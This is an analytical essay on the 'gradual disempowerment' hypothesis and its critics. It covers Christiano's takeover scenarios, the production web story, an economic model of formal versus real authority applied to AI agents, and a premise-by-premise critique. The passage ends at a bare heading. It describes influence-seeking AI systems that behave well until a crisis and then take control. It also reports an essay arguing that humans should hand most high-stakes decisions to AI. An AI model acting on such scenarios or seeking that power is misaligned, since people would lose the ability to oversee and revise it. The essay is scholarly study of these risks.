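# Formal human authority in the gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

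## The 2025 argument and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of their institutions while keeping every official power over them. In one version, a democracy still holds elections, and the elected politicians still sign the laws. But AI systems advise the politicians on what to propose, draft the bills and carry out the laws, because they do this work faster and more cheaply than officials can. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe such a state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They worry that its citizens would have less and less say over what it did, even though they had lost no vote or office.

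Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper as a preprint in January 2025. In July, an eleven-page version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report an experiment, and this one relies mostly on reasoning about incentives.

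"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them and because they cannot run without people. Both reasons weaken as AI systems take over more of the labour and the thinking. Institutions also already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may make them better at pursuing those things. Trouble in one area then spreads to the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and a changed culture alters how people vote and what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. They count that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

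### Alignment of machines and of societies

In AI research, alignment usually means that an AI system does what its developers or users intend. In the narrowest case, single-single alignment, one system reliably does what one person or developer intends. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole societies. In their sense, an economy, a state or a culture is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want.

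One of the two properties can hold without the other. Suppose that every firm in an industry buys a purchasing agent that follows instructions perfectly. To keep up with competitors, each manager tells the agent to cut costs, and the agents drop every supplier that still employs people. Every agent has done what its manager asked, but together the managers may have helped to build an economy that none of them would have chosen. This is why the six authors think that single-single alignment would not be enough. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led an alignment-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, defended the same claim in an interview recorded in August 2025 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. That is his personal estimate, and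 one can take the argument seriously without sharing it.

Kulveit and colleagues use the coffee supply as an example of an economy that serves people. Growers, shippers and cafés earn a living by providing coffee to people who will pay for it, so a city has coffee in the morning even though nobody has the job of making sure it does. Buying coffee is a small instance of explicit alignment, the influence people exert through deliberate acts such as voting, buying, striking or giving orders.

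Implicit alignment is harder to notice. The growers, dockers and baristas are people too, and whoever runs the coffee trade has to pay them, keep the work bearable and give way to at least some of their demands. This happens without anyone voting for it, because the trade needs human labour and thought, and it would stop if that need disappeared. Explicit alignment would then suffer as well. A fully automated café would still sell coffee to anyone with money, but most people get their money by working.

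States depend on people in a similar way, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Culture's dependence on people is less obvious. Customs and beliefs survive through the people who carry them, so a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would not have lasted long. Once machines take over production, this no longer limits how far a culture can drift. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a largely critical reply to the paper, agrees with this point.

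Societal alignment is a less precise notion than the alignment of a single machine. A user can say whether a program did what they intended, but people in a society want many incompatible things, and a state can serve one class well while neglecting another. A society run by a dozen billionaires for their own benefit would be well aligned with those billionaires. The definition therefore leaves some room for dispute over whether a given future would disempower humanity or only most of it, and several critics have used this ambiguity in their arguments.

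### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but remain well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose the means to meet basic needs.

Duvenaud described to Wiblin how one might turn into the other. At first the average person does very well. Almost every service gets better and cheaper, and families live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. This could last a long time. The dangerous phase begins when a basic resource, perhaps land or energy, limits growth and people have to compete with machines for it. A small group living on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent" to the government or others in the economy, because the same land and sunlight could support millions of simulated beings who, on some views, have a better moral claim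 to them.

He acknowledged that this last step was uncertain. People might collect a small rent from an enormous economy indefinitely, and he called the question of whether their property rights would hold "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story". Unlike relative disempowerment, absolute disempowerment therefore assumes that a rich but idle population eventually fails to defend what it owns. Relative disempowerment is also where formal authority, the recognised right to set or change an institution's goals, would look most intact from outside. Shareholders could receive large dividends and attend every annual meeting without noticeably affecting what the company did.

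### How the scenario differs from a takeover or a power grab

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that requires no jump in AI ability and no plot. In the sudden takeover familiar from writing on AI safety, the abilities of one system jump, or several systems turn on their operators together, and they outmanoeuvre the people who might have stopped them. In the gradual process, each step may be lawful, and many will be welcome at the time to those who take them. A developer could examine every model for hidden hostile aims, find none, and have no effect on the process, because the pressure comes from what customers, voters and ministries ask of the models and from what happens to those who ask for less.

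A power grab by people is also different from gradual disempowerment. A president, or the head of an AI company, might use obedient AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials who could have refused an unlawful order. The result would be power concentration, in which a few people hold most of the influence. At the end of gradual disempowerment, humans no longer hold most of the influence, and the six authors argue that this could happen without anyone trying to seize power. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he does not especially fear a new party that wins office and stays there. He expects competitive pressure to constrain whichever party governs so tightly that the party ends up disempowering the population.

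The two processes are not always easy to separate, even in his own account. He thinks that once 30 or 40 per cent of people have a great deal of free time and energy, governments will no longer be able to tolerate the civil disobedience they put up with today. A minister who signs an order against protest is using power deliberately, whatever pressure led to the order. It may make little difference to the citizens affected, at least for some years, which process is under way.

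### Christiano and the production web

Versions of the idea circulated well before 2025. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a blog post called *What failure looks like*, which tells its story in two parts.

In Part I, Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over short periods, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but badly for what people care about, such as preventing crime. Another of his examples is the difference between wealth on paper and effective control over resources. He expected machine learning to widen the gap. Investors would go on "owning" shares in ever more profitable companies, and some would try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that they had succeeded. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There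 might never be a point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

Part II describes a faster failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as good behaviour brings them more of it. Many of these systems could fail at once during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack, and people would lose control entirely. Christiano added a quieter variant in which leaders find that, "despite their nominal authority", they do not control their automated armies and bureaucracies.

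Kulveit and his co-authors write that Christiano argues sudden disempowerment is unlikely. One commenter on their paper called this inaccurate, and the original post supports the commenter. Christiano rejected the stock image of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else, but Part II of his post describes a sudden loss of control. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, complained that the post left people thinking that no robot army ever seizes the world. Christiano agreed that in his scenario a robot takeover follows shortly after the slow phase, perhaps within about a year. He also conceded that Part I was "misleading" in this respect, because the slow period could seem quite brief to an onlooker. The post is therefore weak support for the idea of a decline over decades.

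A more important difference from the 2025 paper is that Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems do what their operators intend. His median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit, who commented on the 2019 post, now argues with his co-authors that humans could gradually lose influence even if they succeed. In Christiano's quiet variant the army ignores the commander, whereas on the later view the army might obey perfectly and the commander might still hold the order back, because an army that waits for human commanders loses to one that does not.

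That competitive element is prominent in the work of two Berkeley computer scientists, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In *TASRA* (2023), they sorted the harms that AI could do to whole societies by who is accountable for them, beginning with harms for which no one in particular is accountable. They give a real example, the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, which they cannot do in the paper's fictional example, the production web.

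It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it run their staff directly, and variants spread through nearly every industry, replacing even the chief executive in some firms. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Companies that insist on keeping human workers central to their operations cannot match their automated competitors' prices, and almost every company eventually automates or closes. A group of automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing then starts to trade mainly with one another, until the group can operate without outside input. Their objectives are a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives.

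The boards of directors are still in place at this stage. Their members are worried and overwhelmed, and can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure of the answer, they depend on the web's facilities for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The web then uses up farmland, drinking water and even atmospheric oxygen.

Critch and Russell trace the outcome to competition, which rewarded firms for automating and for dealing with other automated firms, and to people's failure to agree on when to slow down. Once the loop had closed, neither production nor consumption gave the companies an incentive to protect human well-being. This is nearly the same idea as the loss of implicit alignment. The 2025 paper extends the reasoning from companies to states and cultures and adds the claim that decline in each speeds up decline in the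 others. The story shows that the steps fit together, but not how likely they are. The firms in it also pursue goals that nobody would have endorsed on reflection, so a sceptic can fairly reply that better alignment of the original management software would have prevented the disaster.

### Sovereignty held "nominally"

The directors of the production web and the politicians who sign machine-drafted laws are in much the same position, with formal authority but little control. Kulveit and colleagues write that people may "nominally" hold sovereignty over a state they no longer direct, and Duvenaud compared the human owners of a machine economy to a "useless head of state".

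Critics ask why people who hold formal authority would let it become nominal. A board can dismiss management and a parliament can repeal a law, and people in those positions tend to guard their powers jealously and would have aligned AI to help them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. The six authors would answer that the holders could still act, but only by losing markets or wars to rivals who were unwilling to accept such losses. The two sides disagree about how much the right to set an institution's goals is worth when using it has those consequences.

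## Formal authority, effective authority and delegation

Whether people would keep control of their institutions depends partly on what control means, which writers often leave undefined. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) argued that people might permanently lose power even to AIs they could shut down. One commenter, Davidmanheim, replied that disempowerment implies losing some control that people have now, and that GideonF had not made explicit what that control was. The terms formal authority, effective authority and delegation make it easier to say what people would be losing.

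Formal authority is the recognised right to set or change an institution's goals, whether or not using the right has any effect. Effective authority is the practical ability to change what the institution does by using that right. A person with formal but no effective authority has only nominal authority. Delegation means letting another person or system decide while keeping the ability to take the decision back. On this definition, an owner who can no longer take a decision back is no longer delegating it but has given it away, even if her contract with the supplier still calls this delegation.

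Effective authority is an ability, so it does not depend on how often someone uses it. An owner who leaves everything to a manager for ten years still has it if she could step in now, find out what is going on and change it. An observer may not be able to tell her apart from an owner who lacks that ability.

### Four tests

Suppose the owner of a chain of bakeries lets an AI system set prices, order flour and draw up the staff rotas. She still has effective authority over the chain if she meets four conditions. She must be able to learn what is happening, for instance that the system has started closing the village shops on weekdays. She must understand the options well enough to know what it would cost to keep those shops open. She must be able to give an instruction that the software and the managers carry out. Finally, she and the business must survive the consequences, because her order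 changes very little if she reopens the shops and a cheaper rival bankrupts her within the year.

An owner can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the remedy depends on which she fails. Better reports would help an owner who does not know what her company is doing, but not one whose company would lose too much by following her decisions. The commander in Christiano's quieter scenario cannot get his orders carried out, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues have in mind would put himself at too great a disadvantage by taking the time to give them.

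Survival is the hardest test to apply, because nearly every decision involves some loss. An owner who gives up a tenth of her profit to keep the village shops open is still running the chain. Her effective authority shrinks as she has to give up more to use it, and there is no exact point at which it disappears. It also matters who bears the loss, since a minister might lose office over a decision that does the ministry no harm.

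### Aghion and Tirole's model

The economists Aghion and Tirole drew a similar distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where they define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose. Their "real authority" is broader than effective authority, because a subordinate with no formal right to decide can have it.

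They explain the gap by differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

In the model, a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as the head of a division, consider at least three projects that look identical at first. Each project would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as perks, new skills or a chance to show his ability. At least one project would turn out badly for the principal and at least one for the agent, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and whoever succeeds learns the profit and private benefit of every project.

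If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite project and receives a benefit of B. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it, because a project that he likes is worth αB to her on average, which is better than nothing. The number α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one. If neither of them has learned anything, they do nothing and she receives nothing. Leaving out the cost of her effort, the principal's expected payoff is:

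EB + (1 − E)eαB

The term EB covers the cases she decides herself. The rest of the formula covers those in which she rubber-stamps the agent's proposal. In those cases the agent has real authority, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

### A worked example with an AI agent

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and the extension to AI is not theirs. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In this example, B is 1, and the owner first employs a human manager, then replaces him with an AI system that almost always finds out what the options are worth. She also becomes much less attentive.

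| Agent | E | e | α | Owner decides | Agent decides | Nothing happens | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.78 |
| AI system, interests close | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0.90 |
| AI system, interests far apart | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0.33 |

The owner has the same formal right in every row of the table. With the AI system she decides 5 per cent of cases instead of 60, and she is better off as long as the system's choices suit her. The table understates this gain because it leaves out the effort she saves by not investigating cases herself. If α drops to 0.3, she loses more than half of her payoff, although she still decides 5 per cent of cases.

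She would gain from switching to the AI system as long as α stayed above about 0.78. But she would also lose much more if α fell. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would lose her 0.56 with the AI system, compared with only 0.12 with the human manager, because he decided just a fifth of the cases.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal has less reason to investigate when a capable agent shares her interests, because her gain from becoming better informed is proportional to 1 − αe. This factor is 0.55 with the human manager and about 0.11 with the well-matched AI system, so with the AI system a sensible owner would spend her time on something else.

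However, the same expression also supports the critics of gradual disempowerment. If α falls to 0.3, the value of looking rises to about 0.70, above its starting value, so an owner who noticed would have good reason to start supervising again. But the model assumes that she knows α, and a real owner might discover the change late. By then the business might also have become so complicated that finding out what it was doing was no longer worth the effort. The formula also does not explain why α might fall, which depends on competition.

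Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give subordinates more real authority. A principal with too many matters to supervise endorses projects that she would have rejected if she had studied them. Urgent decisions leave her less time to investigate. Sharing ownership among several principals also weakens supervision, because each of them receives only part of the benefit of stepping in. This last condition fits an electorate fairly well. A voter who spent a month studying how an AI system distributed housing benefit would do all the work herself and share any improvement with millions of others.

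Even a poorly informed principal need not approve everything. Aghion and Tirole say in a footnote that complete rubber-stamping follows from their assumption that she would rather accept any project the agent likes than have none. If some of his possible proposals would harm her, she can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows that it would not. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify at once and at no cost, because she has to take soft information on trust.

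The distinction between hard and soft information would matter a great deal with an AI agent. A board that could not follow the system's reasoning might still insist on proof that a new plant would stay within its pollution limit, which independent measurements could provide. If the board had only the system's assurance, it would have to rely on α again.

### What it costs to take a decision back

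Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" in a stronger sense than it has here. In their model, a principal who delegates gives the agent the right to decide and cannot overrule the agent's decisions. She may want to do this because people work harder to find good projects when nobody can reject them afterwards. AI systems probably don't need that incentive, so this reason for giving up decisions irrevocably is weak in their case.

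Their "contingent delegation" is closer to delegation in the ordinary sense. The agent goes ahead without asking for approval, and the principal can stop him later, though doing so takes effort or money. Legislators can remove a president, but only through impeachment. A takeover can replace a management team that shareholders have lost patience with, but it may require a large premium.

Suppose that reversing a decision costs the bakery owner 1. She leaves the decision alone if a reversal would gain her 0.5 and reverses it if she would gain 2. This is a reasonable way to run a business, since she still prevents the large losses. Now suppose that the cost rises to 3, perhaps because every week without the system drives customers to a rival. She will never reverse a decision, however well informed she is, even though she still has the right to. Aghion and Tirole consider only costs low enough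 for the principal to step in sometimes. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on what happens when the cost rises beyond that range.

In their basic formula, E measures whether the principal knows enough to choose, which covers the first two tests of effective authority. The formula assumes that subordinates carry out her choice and that she can afford it, so an owner could have an E of 1 and still have only nominal authority.

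### Who decides, and whom the decisions serve

People who warn of disempowerment often conflate the claim that people will stop deciding with the claim that decisions will stop serving them. In the worked example, the owner's share of decisions falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent when she replaces the manager, but her payoff rises. Her payoff collapses later, when α falls, even though her share of decisions stays the same. Figures showing that AI systems make more of a company's or government's decisions are therefore evidence only for the first claim. The second needs evidence about whether the results are what people wanted.

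The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates these losses more finely in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He calls humans disenfranchised when they lack influence over the shape of civilisation. That influence could come through democratic consultation or even the whims of a single human dictator. He calls people incapacitated when they lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives, with food, shelter, friendships and something meaningful to do. Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power and sets aside the slower case in which the world becomes too complex for people to steer, but his terms apply there too. A prosperous population with no say in anything would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

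His third category, domination, is illegitimate power over other people. Some power over others is acceptable. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. One thing that may make power illegitimate is its holder's ability to use it against the interests of the people under it. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales defines domination by this ability, whether or not anyone uses it, although most of his paper concerns cases in which someone does. By that standard, the bakery owner with a well-matched AI system might have a complaint even at a payoff of 0.90, if only the system's good behaviour kept her payoff from falling to 0.33. She would have no such complaint if she could afford to replace the system.

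### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He thinks it could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI system could be better in all these respects. Handing over decisions might even increase people's effective control over their situation, and refusing to do so could be "a grave mistake". He is not worried about politicians signing AI-drafted laws, as long as the systems are well aligned. He compares humans who insist on making the big decisions themselves to a ten-year-old who does the same.

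Control here means getting the results one wants. A taxi passenger does not steer, but she reaches the station more reliably than if she drove herself through a strange city, and she can still change the destination. The worked example supports Davidson when α stays at 0.9, because the owner then gets more of what she wants by deciding less.

AI could also improve the owner's knowledge. Davidson expects that powerful people would have truthful AI advisers to tell them what is in their interests. Suppose such an adviser raised E to 0.9 while the AI running the bakeries kept its e of 0.99 and its α of 0.9. The owner would decide nine cases in ten, and her payoff would be about 0.99, the best result so far. But an owner who has to read and approve every flour order will be slower than a competitor who does not. She must also be able to check what the adviser tells her. If she cannot, she is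 relying on the adviser's α instead of her own judgment, and E has not really risen.

One of the paper's six authors replied under Davidson's post by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's systems served the state as a whole, the author argued, no particular human would have real power over it, and officials would rubber-stamp its decisions. If they served a specific person, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and adjust the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state would neglect its formal purpose of protecting its people. Aghion and Tirole's formula is limited here because it has one principal and therefore one α, whereas an AI system that ran the tax office could have an α of 0.9 for the finance minister and 0.3 for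 most taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues also hold that losing the ability to direct resources is itself a loss, even for people who live comfortably. The payoff formula cannot settle this, because it includes only what the principal receives and gives no weight to her having chosen it. Aghion and Tirole observe that workers care about deciding for themselves what to wear, how to cut their hair and how to live outside work, and that an employer who leaves these decisions to them can pay lower wages. People will evidently give up money to keep some decisions. In the model, though, they do so because they get the haircut they prefer, so a machine that always picked that haircut would satisfy them equally well. Whether it would satisfy real people is a question of values.

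The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further than Davidson, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that the best future is one in which humans do not make most high-stakes decisions. AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to cope with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that, on several plausible views, the quality of a society's decisions matters more than who makes them. We elect representatives instead of voting on every law, we do not let children vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop.

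Davidson mainly claims that aligned AI would give people more of what they want. Bentham's Bulldog expects the systems to reach moral conclusions that many people would reject, for example about the suffering of wild animals, and considers this a reason to let them decide. An AI system that overrode its owner for good moral reasons would have a low α by the owner's own standards. The essay's case therefore depends on a standard of value other than what the people handing over power want. It also depends on how many beings could benefit. Almost all future minds might be digital, and if AI systems were more likely than people to protect them, billions of beings could benefit for every human who lost a say. Anyone who doubts that digital minds can have experiences, or that machines can find moral truths, has less reason to support handing over power.

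Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for the handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming, are good at moral philosophy, and have preferences stable enough to rely on. The systems should also prove themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company, and for a period humans should make the most important decisions in consultation with them. Humans might keep the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

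The comparison with elected representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can dismiss them at the next election. The essay recommends, as one route, giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. Humans would then be a minority and could not vote to undo the arrangement. The essay does require that the systems remain willing to revise their own values, but that would not enable people to revise the systems' powers.

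### Keeping the means of revision

More recently, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People often delegate while keeping the ability to change goals, rules and powers. They argue that the existential danger arises when people permanently lose that ability. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component of a system, but they need a practical ability, exercised through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates.

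Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible path to disempowerment in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems, their influence weakens, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Each step requires its own argument, and evidence that people are transferring decisions does not show that the other steps will follow. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. Citizens of a country under foreign administration for five years, with a firm date for elections, have little influence now but a good chance of regaining it. Citizens who still win most arguments with their government could be in greater long-term danger if they were about to lose the power to replace it.

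This criterion resolves part of the disagreement. Davidson can accept the delegation of any number of decisions, provided that people can take them back, and Kulveit and colleagues need not object to every automated ministry. But Sienicki and Sienicki give no scale or threshold for meaningful influence and do not settle how it should be divided among people, so it is unclear whether a world in which twelve people could revise everything would qualify. The criterion also covers only permanent loss, although two generations without any say in their government would have suffered a serious wrong even if their grandchildren recovered it.

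It is also hard to know in advance whether the means of revision still exist. The four tests can help if one applies them to the whole arrangement instead of to each decision. A finance ministry that lets software assess every tax return might never overrule an assessment. Its ability to revise the arrangement depends on whether ministers could learn that the software was treating people badly, anyone could describe a workable alternative, the ministry could switch to it, and the state could pay its bills in the meantime. A ministry that dismissed its last human assessors ten years ago may not know whether it meets these conditions until it tries to switch.

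## How competition is said to leave human authority without effect

A finance ministry that dismissed its last human tax assessors ten years ago could, in principle, hire new ones and take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that many institutions would do this, because their rivals would get ahead in the meantime. Their reasoning can be stated as six premises and a conclusion, some close to the paper's wording and others reconstructed from it.

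| | Premise | Basis in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institutions serve people partly because they need them. | Close to the paper's wording |
| 2 | AI removes that need. | Partly conditional: the paper describes what follows "if" institutions rely less on people |
| 3 | Rivalry rewards institutions that take people out of decisions. | Close: decision-makers "at all levels" will face pressure to reduce human involvement |
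| 4 | Leaders who use their authority against competitive advantage lose their positions. | Close: those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced" |
| 5 | The AI systems that institutions use serve institutional interests, not the people nominally in charge. | Reconstruction, based mainly on a later comment by one of the authors |
| 6 | Other institutions cannot repair the loss, because influence between them is indifferent to human values and each repair shifts the burden. | Partly reconstruction: the paper calls the process hard to resist, not impossible |
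| | So people keep their formal authority, but using it has no effect. | Reconstruction: the paper predicts that people will be unable to influence outcomes |

Premises 1 and 2 explain why institutions might start to treat people badly, and the other four explain why the people in charge could not stop it. If premise 4 were false, a minister who disliked the results could order something else. If premise 5 were false, she would have capable AI to help her. If premise 6 were false, a law could prevent rivals from exploiting her restraint.

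An invented home insurer shows how the steps connect. Its nine directors have adopted a rule that the company cannot refuse a claim until a person has looked at it, because they think someone who has lost a house deserves at least that.

### Premises 1 and 2: the need for people

At first, employees help uphold the directors' rule. The insurer has 2,000 claims handlers, many of whom live near their customers. When a manager tells them to refuse every flood claim with a missing receipt, some ignore him, some complain, and one sends his memo to a newspaper. He cannot run the department without them, so he backs down.

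In the online discussion after the paper's release, one of its authors made the same point about bureaucracies, arguing that because they run on people, they can do only what people think of and what human staff are willing to carry out.

A commenter objected that many rich people contribute neither labour nor thought and still get others to do what they want. An heir who has never worked keeps her fortune because bankers manage it, judges enforce her contracts and police officers protect her house. They need their wages, and many have homes and savings that the same laws protect. The institutions around the heir still depend on people, though not on her. Her case therefore shows that one person can keep power without contributing anything, but not that a whole population can.

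The objection weakens the premise in one respect. The heir's influence depends on a property right that other people respect. If AI systems enforced such rights as faithfully as judges do now, owners might keep control even if nobody worked. Most people own too little for this to help them much, so the result would be power concentration, which the commenter also thought more likely than everyone losing control.

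Another participant argued that institutions were never well aligned. Companies and bureaucracies have long been taking influence away from people, who have prospered anyway. An economy that pursues growth and ignores inequality may at first make nearly everyone better off, but the further it goes, the more growth diverges from the public good. On this view, AI continues an old trend, and the final step, when the last people stop taking part in decisions, is an ordinary failure to align machines.

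In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi endorses the paper's argument but concedes much of this. thezvi writes that institutions often satisfy human preferences very badly, and can do so because modern economies produce such a large surplus that a poor job is good enough. Many dictatorships treated their subjects terribly even though they depended on their work.

Being needed therefore guarantees people only a minimum standard of treatment, because a ruler who needs workers and soldiers has to keep them alive and fit to work, and avoid provoking a revolt. The history of bad institutions does not refute this weaker version of premise 1, and it makes losing the minimum more alarming. But the weaker version explains less, because a democracy and a dictatorship may need their workers equally. The difference in how they treat them must then come from something else,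 such as elections, courts or a free press, which AI does not automatically remove.

The blogger thezvi quotes a response in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Thezvi answers that no single body was, but that human preferences, though weighted unequally, shaped events more than anything else did, and that people could change or replace a system when it failed them badly enough.

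Premise 2 applies to the insurer once it buys an AI system that reads photographs, policies and repair estimates and settles most claims within a minute. The company keeps about a hundred claims handlers to do the reviews its directors require. A manager who wants to refuse more flood claims can now do so by changing a setting, and the staff who would have ignored him no longer work there.

States could go through a similar change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. If machines also did the fighting and policing, its leaders would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison.

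The link between paying tax and having a say is looser than this suggests. The blogger thezvi does not consider it crucial, and recalls the politician Mitt Romney's remark that 47 per cent of Americans paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. In thezvi's account, ordinary people are protected because they can strike, rebel or simply not be there to do the work. The paper's core claims leave out the ability to rebel physically, which AI could also take away.

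AI may replace office workers years before plumbers or construction workers, and electricians would have considerable bargaining power in an economy that ran on data centres. The researcher Davidad, quoted by thezvi, expects robotics to delay human extinction for 10 to 20 years, but thinks an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five. A continuing need for some workers would mainly protect those workers. It would protect others only if the workers still needed were willing to strike on their behalf.

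People could also lose their economic importance without becoming poorer. If wages fell from 60 per cent of national income to 6 per cent while national income grew twentyfold, households would earn twice as much, but their wages would pay for a much smaller share of what the economy produced. Producers would then have less reason to care what households wanted. This would be relative disempowerment, and many of the people affected might not object.

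### Premise 3: choosing goals and carrying them out

The insurer's cheapest rival has no human reviewers. Reviewing refusals by hand takes the insurer two days and adds 3 per cent to its premiums. This is its cost of control, the competitive disadvantage that an institution accepts to keep people in charge.

A commenter on the paper illustrated the competitive pressure with two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. The first pays one person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers. The second buys ten AI workers. Investors prefer the second firm, which cuts its prices, takes customers from the first firm and eventually bankrupts it. A critic replied that this showed only how people might lose their jobs, since the second firm could still have human shareholders who collected its profits and decided how to spend them.

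The reply shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. It could mean only that competition removes people from the work and the daily decisions, or that it also stops them from choosing what the institution is for.

Speed is the usual reason given for expecting competition to leave human authority without effect. A supporter of the gradual disempowerment argument wrote that once software can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision is committing suicide. This is convincing for decisions about prices or individual insurance claims, but less so for a decision that a board takes once a year. An insurer's directors can spend an afternoon discussing whether the company should maximise profit or serve its policyholders, and its claims system can keep running while they talk.

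thezvi thinks that rivalry takes people out of decisions even when they have set the goal, and proposes this as a seventh premise that the paper does not state. AI systems will increasingly act without any owner's practical control, because autonomy is more efficient. Someone who wants a particular result does best to give an AI system that goal and set it free to gather resources. If she keeps intervening, she will lose to someone with a different goal who does not.

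In this account, a person still chooses the goal at the start but gives up the ability to change it. The blogger does not explain why accepting a new goal occasionally would slow a system down much. One possible reason is that a system that plans ten years ahead wastes some of its investment if the owner changes course in the third year. Another is that many choices that look like execution also settle what a goal means in practice. For example, the insurer's threshold for treating a claim as suspicious determines how generous the company is, whatever the directors have written about fairness.

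The same supporter of the paper illustrated the point with a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The more powerful team then survives. The supporter predicted that Team A would win, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

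The critic asked why both teams could not survive, and argued that with reliable AI the extra condition would put Team B at almost no disadvantage, because its system could gather power exactly as Team A's did and still defer to its humans about how to use that power in the long run. The supporter expected the disadvantage to persist, because checking that a system is reliable would still take a lot of time and resources, and teams that skipped the checks would move faster.

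If keeping people in charge puts a firm at a disadvantage, it matters a great deal whether the firm loses ground once or every year. Take two firms of equal size, only one of which keeps people in charge. If doing so shrinks that firm by a tenth at the outset and has no effect afterwards, it will have about 47 per cent of their combined size for as long as the two grow at the same rate. If that firm instead keeps its initial size but grows by 5 per cent a year while its rival grows by 10, it will have about 9 per cent after fifty years.

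The critic's reply also works better for some goals than for others. A shareholder who wants to pay for an art museum in 2060 can tell her company to grow as fast as possible until then. The insurer's directors want customers to get a fair hearing this year, and they cannot postpone that until the company has beaten its rivals. Competition therefore constrains goals about how an institution behaves more than goals about how its owners eventually spend the proceeds. Premise 3 is plausible for the daily running of an institution, but the arguments support a narrower claim about goals, that people could go on choosing them but could pursue fewer of their choices without losing to competitors.

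### Premises 4 and 5: leaders and the systems that advise them

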